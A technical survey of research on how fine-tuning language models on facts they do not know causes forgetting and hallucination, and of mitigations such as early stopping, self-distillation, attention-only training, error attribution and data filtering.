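| Limited capacity | New facts take up space that old facts need | Damage to many kinds of facts, increasing with the number of new ones |
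| Interference | Storing a new fact also changes the stored facts most similar to it | Damage mainly when new names resemble familiar ones |

To compare them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a country. Some names, like Bergadena, combined pieces of real place names (Bergamo and Pasadena). Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in. The number of places ranged from a thousand to a million.

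The models learned all the invented facts in every run. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak, but with identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because a model that can store a million identifiers with so little forgetting has not run out of space.

The form of the answers hardly mattered. Replacing the real countries with invented country names or random codes still left a drop of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers.

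The researchers then made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each set were to those of real cities, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
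|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady increase fits the interference explanation well, but a guessing habit that spreads to similar questions would produce much the same table. Models usually extend what they learn to similar inputs, so a model that learns to guess the country of "Loc_fcfb46ee" may also guess for other identifiers without changing its answers about cities. The increase does count against a guessing habit that applies equally to all questions, but such a habit was never very plausible.

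The wrong answers could help separate the two explanations. If interference is the cause and the model wrongly places Milan in Greece, the new facts should often have placed the invented names most similar to Milan in Greece too. If the cause is a general habit of guessing, we would expect only that the wrong answers follow the overall mix of countries in the new facts.

### Overlap between stored facts

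Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, called a key, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The memory adds up the stored pairs, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the matrix by the key:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

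A training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds another pair to the matrix. For a subject $x_h$ that the model already knows, the score of answer $y$ changes by

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average answer direction, weighted by the model's current predictions for $x_j$. The first product shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The second is the overlap between the two subjects. If the keys have length 1 and a step on Bergadena raises its score for Greece by 0.10, the same step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.07 at an overlap of 0.7, but by only 0.01 at an overlap of 0.1.

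New facts with different answers push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, the model is more likely to forget $x_h$ when this ratio is large:

$$R_h = \frac{\eta}{m_h}\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor, $d$ is the number of entries in each key, and $M$ is the number of new facts. With the same average squared overlap, 100 times as many new facts have ten times the effect. Facts with narrow leads are easier to lose, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts were affected more.

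*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) similarly divides one training example's effect on another into the similarity between the two examples, the gap between prediction and label, and a normalization term. Training loss reflects the gap but not the similarity, so two unknown examples with a loss of 4.6 could do very different amounts of harm, depending on how closely their subjects resemble those the model already knows.

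This suggests ranking flagged demonstrations by their overlap with facts a developer wants to protect, which the developer can measure before training. But the experiments compared whole sets of invented names, so they don't show how well this would rank individual demonstrations.

The formula also wrongly predicts which of the two experiments causes more forgetting, if we use the measured similarities as overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 have an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places have an $S_h$ of at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points of forgetting and the name-like places caused 10.3.

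This may be because representations in a language model often share a large common component, which raises every cosine without making the subjects easier to confuse. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer, but neither was true in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even that seems to require a better measure of overlap.

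### Harm to other kinds of questions

Using a regression, Gekhman and colleagues linked unknown training examples to lower accuracy, even on question types absent from the training data. If interference requires similar subjects, this lower accuracy looks more like the result of a habit of guessing than of interference. Newer work suggests that the harm can also spread through similar wording.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pre-training and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about all four attributes. In each of four runs, every fact about one attribute was unknown and the rest were known.

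On average, accuracy on known people fell from 54.0% to 24.9% for the type with unknown facts, but only to 52.5% for the other types. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to 16.4%. Dang and colleagues think accuracy fell less on the other invented types than on the real questions because the training data still included known examples of those types.

Known examples of the same type also reduced the harm. When the researchers replaced 5% of one type's facts with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy barely fell. When they removed the rest, leaving only the unknown 5%, accuracy fell sharply. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer questions of that type, but accuracy on EntityQuestions fell faster too. A hundred unknown birth years may therefore do more harm in a dataset with no known birth years than in one with thousands.

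To find out how the damage spreads, Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested it on variants. One training question asked whether a person's birth year is an odd number. A variant with a different meaning but similar words asked whether it is an even number, and another had the same meaning but very different words. The table gives average results over 12 kinds of reasoning questions:

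| Test question | Share of words in common | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording evidently matters much more than meaning. Short factual questions share many words, so harm to an unseen type of question is weaker evidence for a guessing habit than it first appears. But shared wording is not enough by itself. Kaplan and colleagues asked about identifiers and real places in exactly the same words, and the questions about identifiers did almost no damage. Severe forgetting may require both similar subjects and similar wording, though neither study varied the two together.

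Dang and colleagues attribute the damage to reduced attention to the person's name. Training on unknown facts lowered the model's attention to the name when it began to answer, and accuracy fell as well. A penalty on changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the harm for the affected type and for EntityQuestions. But on EntityQuestions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so attention to names can't fully explain the harm.

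Zucchet and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their small biography models. When they fine-tuned these models on new people, accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but attention patterns barely changed. They reproduced the main results in a simple network without attention, which suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward layers, where models store many of their facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this explanation better, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

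The results may disagree because the models differed. Zucchet and colleagues' models had seen only biographies and were then trained on more text of the same form, whereas Qwen had to answer questions and had learned about the invented people only recently. Qwen's knowledge of them may have been easy to disrupt without being erased. Adding some known facts at the end of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even for types of facts that the added examples didn't cover.

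The timing of the damage in both studies is a problem for methods that wait for a model to fit unknown examples. Zucchet and colleagues saw old knowledge collapse before the models had learned much about the new people. Dang and colleagues measured large losses after three epochs, although they suggest that the model needed closer to 20 to learn most of the unknown facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, forgetting closely followed the learning of new facts. Known facts made up half of that training set and may have delayed the damage.

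### What forgetting tests leave out

The interference experiments explain why models lose facts they knew well, but they can't rule out that the models also learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, because the test set contained none. A model that kept its answer about Milan but started to invent birth years for people like Estes would have a forgetting score of zero.

Kang and colleagues' results make this outcome plausible. Their models used the blind guess mainly on unfamiliar questions and usually answered familiar ones correctly. Such a habit should affect HighlyKnown facts least.

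The comparison with known-only training doesn't solve the problem either. In both of Kaplan and colleagues' training sets, every demonstration gives an answer rather than saying "I don't know". If training only on answers is enough to create the habit, both models will acquire it, and comparing them won't reveal it.

A better test would start with a model that sometimes abstains and fine-tune it on datasets with different shares of unknown facts. Researchers would then measure how often it answers questions about unfamiliar people and how accurately it recalls facts it knew before. Using both name-like subjects and random identifiers would show whether the same demonstrations cause both harms.

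Removing unknown examples can't undo what pre-training has done, such as the overconfidence about unseen people in Zucchet and colleagues' models.

### Tracing errors back to their sources

Instead of asking which examples a model learns slowly, a developer can start from its errors and look for the examples that encourage them. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, did this for summarization. They collected a few faulty summaries, corrected them by hand, and made two copies of the model from an early point in training. One copy took a few training steps toward the corrected summaries and the other toward the faulty ones. Each training example then received the score

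$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y'; \theta^{\text{correct}}) - \ell(x', y'; \theta^{\text{error}})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the two $\theta$s are the weights of the copies. A training example with a loss of 3.0 under the first copy and 2.4 under the second scores 0.6, which suggests that it encourages the errors. The researchers used the 500 highest and 500 lowest scores to train a small classifier, which then rated the whole dataset.

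For a test with known answers, they swapped names in a small part of XSum's training summaries, for example replacing "England" with "China". Each type of swap affected between 0.35% and 1.17% of the data. Using only five faulty summaries per swap, the method achieved a mean average precision of 93.2%, which averages precision over all cutoffs. A random ranking scored 0.8%, and searching for training examples with similar words scored 12.9%. TracIn, which compares the gradients of training examples with those of the errors, scored 3.2%.

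Comparing faulty and corrected summaries was essential. For the swap of London and Belfast, the score fell from 96.4% to 17.7% without the comparison, but only to 86.5% without the classifier. Training on a faulty summary affects the model in many ways unrelated to the wrong name, and subtracting the effect of the corrected version removes most of those other effects.

The method also worked on errors that occur naturally in a dataset of New York Times articles. Here Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 summaries that named people who did not appear in the article:

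| Training examples removed | Summaries with an unsupported person | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 44.5 |
| 23,000, chosen by an automatic name check | 7.1% | 44.9 |
| 20,000, chosen by error attribution | 11.9% | 43.8 |
| 50,000, chosen by error attribution | 5.2% | 42.5 |

The best result required removing 50,000 examples, more than half of which had passed the automatic name check. Some of the examples that passed contained errors the check had missed, but others were probably sound. The retrained model might also have named fewer people overall, which would lower the error rate without making the model more accurate.

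Scoring takes little compute once the corrections exist. The copies need only three to five training steps each, and computing every example's loss under both takes about two-thirds as much compute as one epoch. TracIn, by contrast, needs a separate gradient for every training example. Training a model until it makes the errors and retraining it after removing the flagged examples each take more compute than scoring.

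Applying the method to SFT would require deciding what counts as a correction. If a model invents a birth year, replacing it with the true year would mostly teach the copies about that person. Replacing it with "I don't know" would target the habit of guessing, but it might also raise the score of every demonstration that gives a direct answer. Including some correct answers about well-known people in both sets of training steps could help keep the method from flagging known facts. Ladhak and colleagues tested only errors one can check against a supplied input, such as unsupported names or omitted details, so it is unclear whether this would work for true facts the model doesn't know.

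### Scoring examples by a hallucination trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that needs no corrected errors. A developer describes a trait, such as a tendency to make things up, and an automated process generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average internal activity during responses with the trait minus its average during responses without it, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a "difference in means." Adding the hallucination vector to a model's internal activity made the model invent information.

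The score for a training example compares the demonstrated response $y_i$ with the response $\hat y_i$ that the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta_i = \left(\bar a(x_i, y_i) - \bar a(x_i, \hat y_i)\right)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activity over a response and $v$ is the persona vector. A high score predicts that training on the example will strengthen the trait.

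Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and low-scoring conversations usually had the opposite effect. This remained true after another language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. The less obvious examples that promoted hallucination included answers to requests that lacked necessary details. A knowledge probe would probably not detect these, because the missing information is about what the user wants.

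Comparing each demonstration with the model's own response could help find unknown examples. If the model would have abstained when asked when John Estes was born, a demonstration that answers "1987" might move its activity toward the hallucination vector. If the model would have answered "1975" with equal confidence, the score may be close to zero, even though the loss on "1987" is high. The score would then identify demonstrations that replace an abstention with a guess, which is the first harm. It would be less useful for detecting forgetting, because a model can lose a fact about Milan without becoming more likely to make things up.

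Scoring takes one pass over each demonstration, plus generating a new response to each prompt. If the new response is about as long as the demonstrated one, this again takes roughly two-thirds of the computation of one training epoch, but generating text token by token makes it slower in practice. Anthropic's tests measured the effect of whole groups of conversations on a trait, so they don't show what share of the high-scoring conversations contained facts the model didn't know.

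## Stopping early or limiting what late training can change

Early stopping works as a filter that doesn't require the developer to flag which facts the model already knows. In the four-epoch example, a developer who stops after epoch 2 gets a model that assigns a probability of 0.85 to the known fact and 0.05 to the unknown one. The model has learned most of what it can from the known fact and has not memorized the unknown one.

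But early stopping removes less of the unknown demonstration's influence than deleting it would. The push on the unknown answer, one minus its probability, is 0.98 after epoch 1 and 0.95 after epoch 2, compared with 0.70 and 0.15 for the known answer. The unknown demonstration therefore influences the weights throughout, even though the model hasn't fitted it. If it teaches the model to answer birth-year questions with a year, early stopping won't undo that.

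### What the best checkpoint preserves

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the best checkpoint came at 5 to 10 epochs. Continuing to epoch 50 reduced test accuracy, and the reduction was larger when the model didn't already know more of the training facts. Accuracy fell 4.2 points when half the facts were unknown and 11.7 points, from 37.5% to 25.8%, when all of them were.

Most of the accuracy lost in the all-unknown run was on HighlyKnown test questions, where it dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy on Unknown questions rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

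Removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at the best checkpoint, but it made a large difference after 50 epochs. Judged by accuracy alone, stopping at the right time therefore did about as well as a perfect filter. But stopping early could not make unknown examples useful. Even at its best, the run trained only on unknown examples scored 6.0 points lower than the run trained on the natural mix of facts.

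Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The model trained on data in which half the facts were unknown to it answered every test question at both checkpoints, so even the better checkpoint got 57% of the questions wrong. Because every demonstration gave an answer, stopping early could not teach the model to say "I don't know". These results support using early stopping to protect against factual forgetting, but not to prevent guessing about unfamiliar people.

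### Choosing when to stop

The usual way to choose a stopping point is to keep the checkpoint that does best on clean validation data. For SFT, the obvious validation set is a held-out portion of the demonstrations, where guessing can lower the loss. When a model switches from "I don't know" to guessing a birth year, its loss on unfamiliar people falls, so the change would look like an improvement.

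A better validation set would include questions the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning, to detect forgetting, and questions about unfamiliar people, to detect guessing. Wrong answers would lose points.

Random errors in the validation labels matter less than one might expect. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. A classifier with a true accuracy of $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

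$$0.6a + \frac{0.4}{9}(1-a) \approx 0.04 + 0.56a$$

Measured accuracy rises and falls with true accuracy, so on average both peak at the same epoch. Differences between epochs shrink to 56% of their true size, so the developer needs a larger validation set to see them. This holds only if the label errors are random. If the validation labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, a network that learns those mistakes will appear to improve.

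Holding out data also leaves less for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. Test accuracy was 80.3% when they held out 5% of the data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Their method, Label Wave, needs no validation data and reached 81.6%.

Label Wave counts how many training examples get a different prediction than they did one epoch earlier:

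$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{(t)} \neq \hat y_i^{(t-1)}\right]$$

where $\hat y_i^{(t)}$ is the predicted class of example $i$ after epoch $t$. The count falls while the network learns the general pattern, because its predictions settle down. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, this disturbs its predictions for other examples and the count rises. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs and keeps the checkpoint at the first low point.

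In nearly all the published comparisons, the chosen checkpoint was within one percentage point of the best test accuracy in the run. Most of these comparisons used image networks, but the checkpoint chosen for a small classifier of news articles was also within about half a point. In two settings, the chosen checkpoint has a higher accuracy than the reported maximum, which is impossible within a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not be meaningful. Yuan and colleagues say the method doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, since the count may never rise.

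Label Wave would be hard to use for SFT. A three-epoch run allows only two comparisons between epochs, although a developer could check more often. A bigger problem is that predictions on unknown facts may be most stable after the model has memorized them, in which case Label Wave would stop too late. Before memorization, the model's most likely answer for Estes might change from 1975 to 1981 to 1987 between checks, and once it has memorized the year, the answer stops changing.

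Baygorrea and Gomes tested another stopping rule that needs no validation data. They multiply the normalized entropy of each prediction by its normalized distance from an even guess across the classes. The product is zero when the prediction is either even or completely certain. With ten classes, it is highest when the top class has a probability of about 0.76. The rule stops training when the average product over all examples peaks.

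On MNIST with up to 40% of labels wrong, this confidence-based rule did about as well as established stopping rules. With 60% or more wrong, the peak came after memorization had begun, so the rule stopped too late and lost much more accuracy than the others. It also did worse when every wrong label was simply the next digit, such as a 3 labeled "4", because the peak came within the first two epochs, which was too early.

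### When memorization does no harm

All of these rules assume that memorization eventually makes a network worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found that this wasn't true of some image networks in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labeled photographs, and added 1,400 photographs of cars randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had memorized all the cars, and early stopping gave them no visible benefit.

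To explain how both outcomes are possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyzed a simpler learner called a kernel method, in which a fixed measure of similarity determines how each example affects predictions for the others. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random labels, $\mu_1$ the strength of the part of the kernel that learns the shared rule, and $\mu_\star$ the strength of the part that can fit individual exceptions. In the limit of many examples and many dimensions, and with no other regularization, early stopping helps exactly when

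$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

The threshold is 1.03 with 10% random labels and 0.55 with 40%, so early stopping helps more kernels when there is more noise. A learner with enough separate capacity for exceptions can memorize them with little effect on its other predictions. The gains from stopping can also be small. For one kernel, early stopping begins to help when more than 26% of the labels are random, and the highest contour line on the published map of the gains is 0.4 percentage points.

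This seems to conflict with the Label Wave experiments, in which an 18-layer image network clearly got worse as it memorized wrong labels. The amount of noise may explain part of the difference. With two classes, a random label is correct half the time, so when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová replaced the cars with randomly labeled cats and dogs, only about 10% of all the training labels would have been wrong. In many of the Label Wave tests, about 40% were wrong.

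Neither these experiments nor those of Baygorrea and Gomes involved fine-tuning a language model. The closest parallel is the experiment with invented places, in which name-like places caused far more forgetting than random identifiers. The benefit of stopping early may therefore depend as much on which facts are unknown as on how many are.

### Whether one to three epochs is short enough

Published SFT recipes use far fewer than 50 epochs. *mSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for OLMo 2, OLMo 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, two to three for DeepSeek-R1, and four for Magistral. The older Nemotron-4 had one epoch on code, then three on general data. If the harm began only after five to ten epochs, as it did for PaLM 2-S, most of these runs would end before it started.

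But the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much training has changed a model. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 questions in batches of 128, which gives 48 weight updates per epoch, so accuracy peaked after roughly 240 to 480 updates. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* used 16,000 questions in batches of 16, which gives 1,000 updates per epoch, and a learning rate five times as high. Accuracy on known facts peaked within the first two epochs.

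On Alpaca, the peak came at epoch 3, but Dang and colleagues measured large losses after three epochs on invented people. A run of two or three epochs may therefore end before, at or after the peak. The number of epochs is even less informative when a fact appears in several demonstrations, since two epochs on five demonstrations of the same fact train the model on it ten times.

A short run offers even less protection against guessing, because that habit could form within the first epoch.

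### Tasks that need longer training

Stopping training when factual accuracy peaks can be too early for other purposes. In 2022, OpenAI trained the SFT version of InstructGPT for 16 epochs. The validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but human raters preferred the models trained longer.

Reasoning data can show the same conflict. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long, model-written reasoning, with 51,200 weight updates in each run. The model averaged 17% on mathematics and science tests after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. Scores kept improving while the validation loss rose, and leveled off when the model could predict almost every token of its training examples.

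A model that has reached that point has also memorized any unknown facts in those examples. Kopiczko and colleagues report no more forgetting than after one epoch on the large dataset, but 1,600 examples probably contain far fewer unknown facts than 51,200. Part of the gain also came from models learning to finish their responses within the length limit. They finished only 24% after one epoch of training and about 89% after 32. The result supports repeating reasoning demonstrations, but not demonstrations full of obscure facts.

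Most SFT datasets mix several kinds of task, and Gekhman and colleagues warned that early stopping may work less well when the tasks have different best stopping points. Koh and colleagues found such differences when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ten datasets at once. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, and after 2.75 on SciQ, a set of science questions, so any single stopping point would be too late for one or too early for the other.

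Their method, mSFT, stops training on each dataset separately. It trains on all of them for a while, finds the dataset whose validation accuracy peaked first, returns to the checkpoint at that peak, and continues without that dataset. It then repeats this with the rest. Returning to the checkpoint is necessary because removing one of the ten datasets shifted the best stopping points of the others by an average of 0.91 epochs.

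mSFT raised average accuracy across six models and ten tests from 61.9% to 63.7%. Koh and colleagues reported scores on the same validation data they used to choose checkpoints, so some of the gain may come from that selection. The method could limit fabrication if the unknown facts were concentrated in one dataset and that dataset's validation score penalized wrong answers. It can't help when a single dataset mixes obscure facts with tasks that need more training.

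### Staying close to an earlier model

A developer who needs a long run can instead limit how much the later epochs change. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in training as a "teacher" and penalizes the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions. The loss for a token is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\left(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{(\tau)}_{\theta}\right)$$

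The first term is the ordinary loss on the demonstrated token $y$. The KL term is zero when the model and the teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which makes both sets of probabilities more peaked before the comparison.

Suppose the teacher spreads its probability evenly over 100 birth years. Ordinary training keeps pushing the probability of 1987 toward 100%. With self-distillation at these settings, the loss for this token is lowest when the model gives 1987 about 51% and divides the rest evenly among the other years. Greedy decoding would still output 1987, so the model can learn the fact, but training on this token stops changing the weights much sooner.

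Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with other ways of limiting change in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using equal numbers of known and unknown facts:

| Training method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Low-rank adapters | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
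| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting and still let the model learn nearly all the new facts. The penalty on weight changes helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making smaller updates. In a separate test with invented places, matching the teacher on only its 76 most likely tokens worked almost as well as matching it on all tokens, while matching it on 76 random tokens didn't help. The benefit seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

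The same property could preserve a guessing habit. In the main experiment, the teacher had already trained for one epoch on demonstrations that all gave answers. If it learned to guess during that epoch, the penalty would push the model to keep guessing. A teacher saved before fine-tuning might preserve more abstentions, but in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, using such a teacher slowed the learning of new facts and led to the lowest accuracy on known ones.

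Self-distillation also adds roughly a third to the computation, because the teacher has to make predictions for every batch, and it requires memory for a second copy of the model.

### Training only the attention layers

The attention-only run in the table comes closer to a filter. With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model could still learn the question format but could barely memorize new answers. Like early stopping, freezing needs no flags, but it doesn't depend on choosing the right epoch. However, it also blocks new facts the developer wants the model to learn.

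Training only part of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results. When one part was trained, the model learned 8.6% of the unknown facts and had 91.8% accuracy on known ones. When another part was trained, it learned 24.2% of the unknown facts and its accuracy on known ones was 88.3%.

Attention-only training may not work as well in larger models. In an appendix on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan and colleagues report that restricting training to the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer.

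### The comparison on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation and attention-only training in their Alpaca experiment, without telling either method which facts were unknown. They measured factual accuracy on the same 229 well-known facts as for ordinary SFT. For helpfulness they used AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to 200 instructions with reference responses:

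| Training method | Factual accuracy, epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Points below the peak at epoch 5 | AlpacaEval preference, epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 7.4 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 0.9 | 47.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had a factual accuracy of about 82% and an AlpacaEval score of about 39%, so all three methods made it more helpful. Self-distillation and attention-only training also made it slightly more accurate.

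Stopping ordinary SFT at epoch 3, when it peaked at 86.9%, would have given the most accurate model. Self-distillation fell short of that peak by 1.7 points (about four questions) and attention-only training by 0.9 points (about two). Both gaps are measured from ordinary SFT's best result, so they don't show that the other two methods lost accuracy during their own training. Choosing the best epoch with the same 229 questions also biases the peak upward.

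The AlpacaEval scores, however, would have led the developer to stop at epoch 4, when ordinary SFT had already lost 15 of those correct answers. Self-distillation largely avoided this small-scale conflict between honesty and helpfulness. Self-distillation's two-point lead in AlpacaEval is too small to count as an improvement, because the untrained model's score alone varied by two points between evaluations. The lower score for attention-only training is also uncertain, since that run had reached 50.3% at epoch 2 with a factual accuracy of 85.2%.

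For a short run, checking factual accuracy at every epoch and stopping at the peak may work as well as either alternative. Self-distillation is mainly worth its extra computation when the run has to continue for other tasks.

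## Removing, relabelling or rewriting flagged examples

A developer who has flagged the John Estes demonstration can delete it or change its answer to "I don't know". If the birth year is one detail in a longer response, the developer can also cut only that detail. Unlike early stopping or self-distillation, these edits require knowing which demonstrations, or parts of them, go beyond the model's knowledge.

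### Deleting whole demonstrations

Gekhman and colleagues found that deleting the Unknown questions affected accuracy only in long runs. Up to the best checkpoint, the Unknown questions neither helped nor did measurable harm, even when they made up half of the 6,142 questions and the filter left only 3,071. After 50 epochs, the benefit of the filter grew with the share of Unknown questions. One drawback they mention is that a deleted question can no longer teach the model to express uncertainty.

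A short answer is easy to compare with a model's own answers, but a response to "Tell me about Paris" has no single correct wording. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with NOVA. The model writes $K$ responses to each instruction before fine-tuning, and NOVA uses them to measure familiarity in two ways.

One measure is how well the responses agree with each other. NOVA represents each response by the model's internal activity at its last token, a vector of $d$ numbers, and computes

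$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. A low value means that the responses are similar. With fewer responses than vector entries the determinant is zero, so a practical version has to add a small constant to the matrix.

The other measure, $F_{\text{res}}$, is based on how many responses agree with the demonstration. A language-inference model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, groups the responses that imply each other and finds the group that best matches the demonstration. $F_{\text{res}}$ is that group's share of the $K$ responses. For example, if seven of ten responses give John Estes's birth year as 1987, matching the demonstration, $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.7. The familiarity score is $F_{\text{res}}/F_{\text{ins}}$.

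Si and colleagues noticed early on that selecting by familiarity alone made models worse at following instructions. NOVA therefore averages each demonstration's familiarity rank with its rank under a reward model, a network trained to predict experts' judgments of quality. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the top 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and compared the result with other ways of choosing 5%:

| Training data | FActScore, biographies | Facts per biography | MT-Bench |
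|---|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 41.9 | 32.0 | 64.3 |
| 5% by instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 46.7 | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| 5% by quality and diversity (CaR) | 46.9 | 41.1 | 65.4 |
| 5% by usefulness as an example in a prompt (Nuggets) | 47.2 | 42.3 | 66.2 |
| 5% by NOVA | 50.5 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
| 5% by NOVA's quality rank only | 43.7 | not reported | 65.2 |
| 5% by NOVA's familiarity rank only | 55.6 | not reported | 48.6 |

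MT-Bench is a set of open-ended requests, with responses graded by another language model. In the main comparison, every model answered every biography request, so refusals did not inflate the FActScores.

Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most factual biographies and by far the worst MT-Bench score. The MT-Bench score was probably low because two long responses rarely imply each other in full, so the familiarity score tends to be higher for short, simple responses. Adding the quality rank brought MT-Bench back to the level of the full dataset but lowered factuality by 5.1 points.

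NOVA's gain over the full dataset was 8.6 points, but the three other methods gained about 5 points without considering familiarity, and IFD even gives priority to difficult demonstrations. Much of NOVA's gain might therefore come from training on about 2,600 demonstrations instead of 52,000. The main comparisons don't include a random 5% of the dataset, which would help settle this. Selecting by quality rank alone gained only 1.8 points, which suggests that a smaller dataset isn't enough to produce the larger gains, although high-quality responses may also contain more obscure facts.

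The biographies also differ in length. NOVA's model wrote fewer false statements than Nuggets' but also fewer true ones. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 17 true and 17 false statements per biography for NOVA, compared with 20 true and 22 false for Nuggets.

### Changing the answer to "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also kept the Unknown questions and replaced their answers with "I don't know". In the dataset that was half Unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at its best checkpoint and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers got 43.0% right, but of all the questions, so it is fairer to count every test question for both models:

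| Training data | Checkpoint | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

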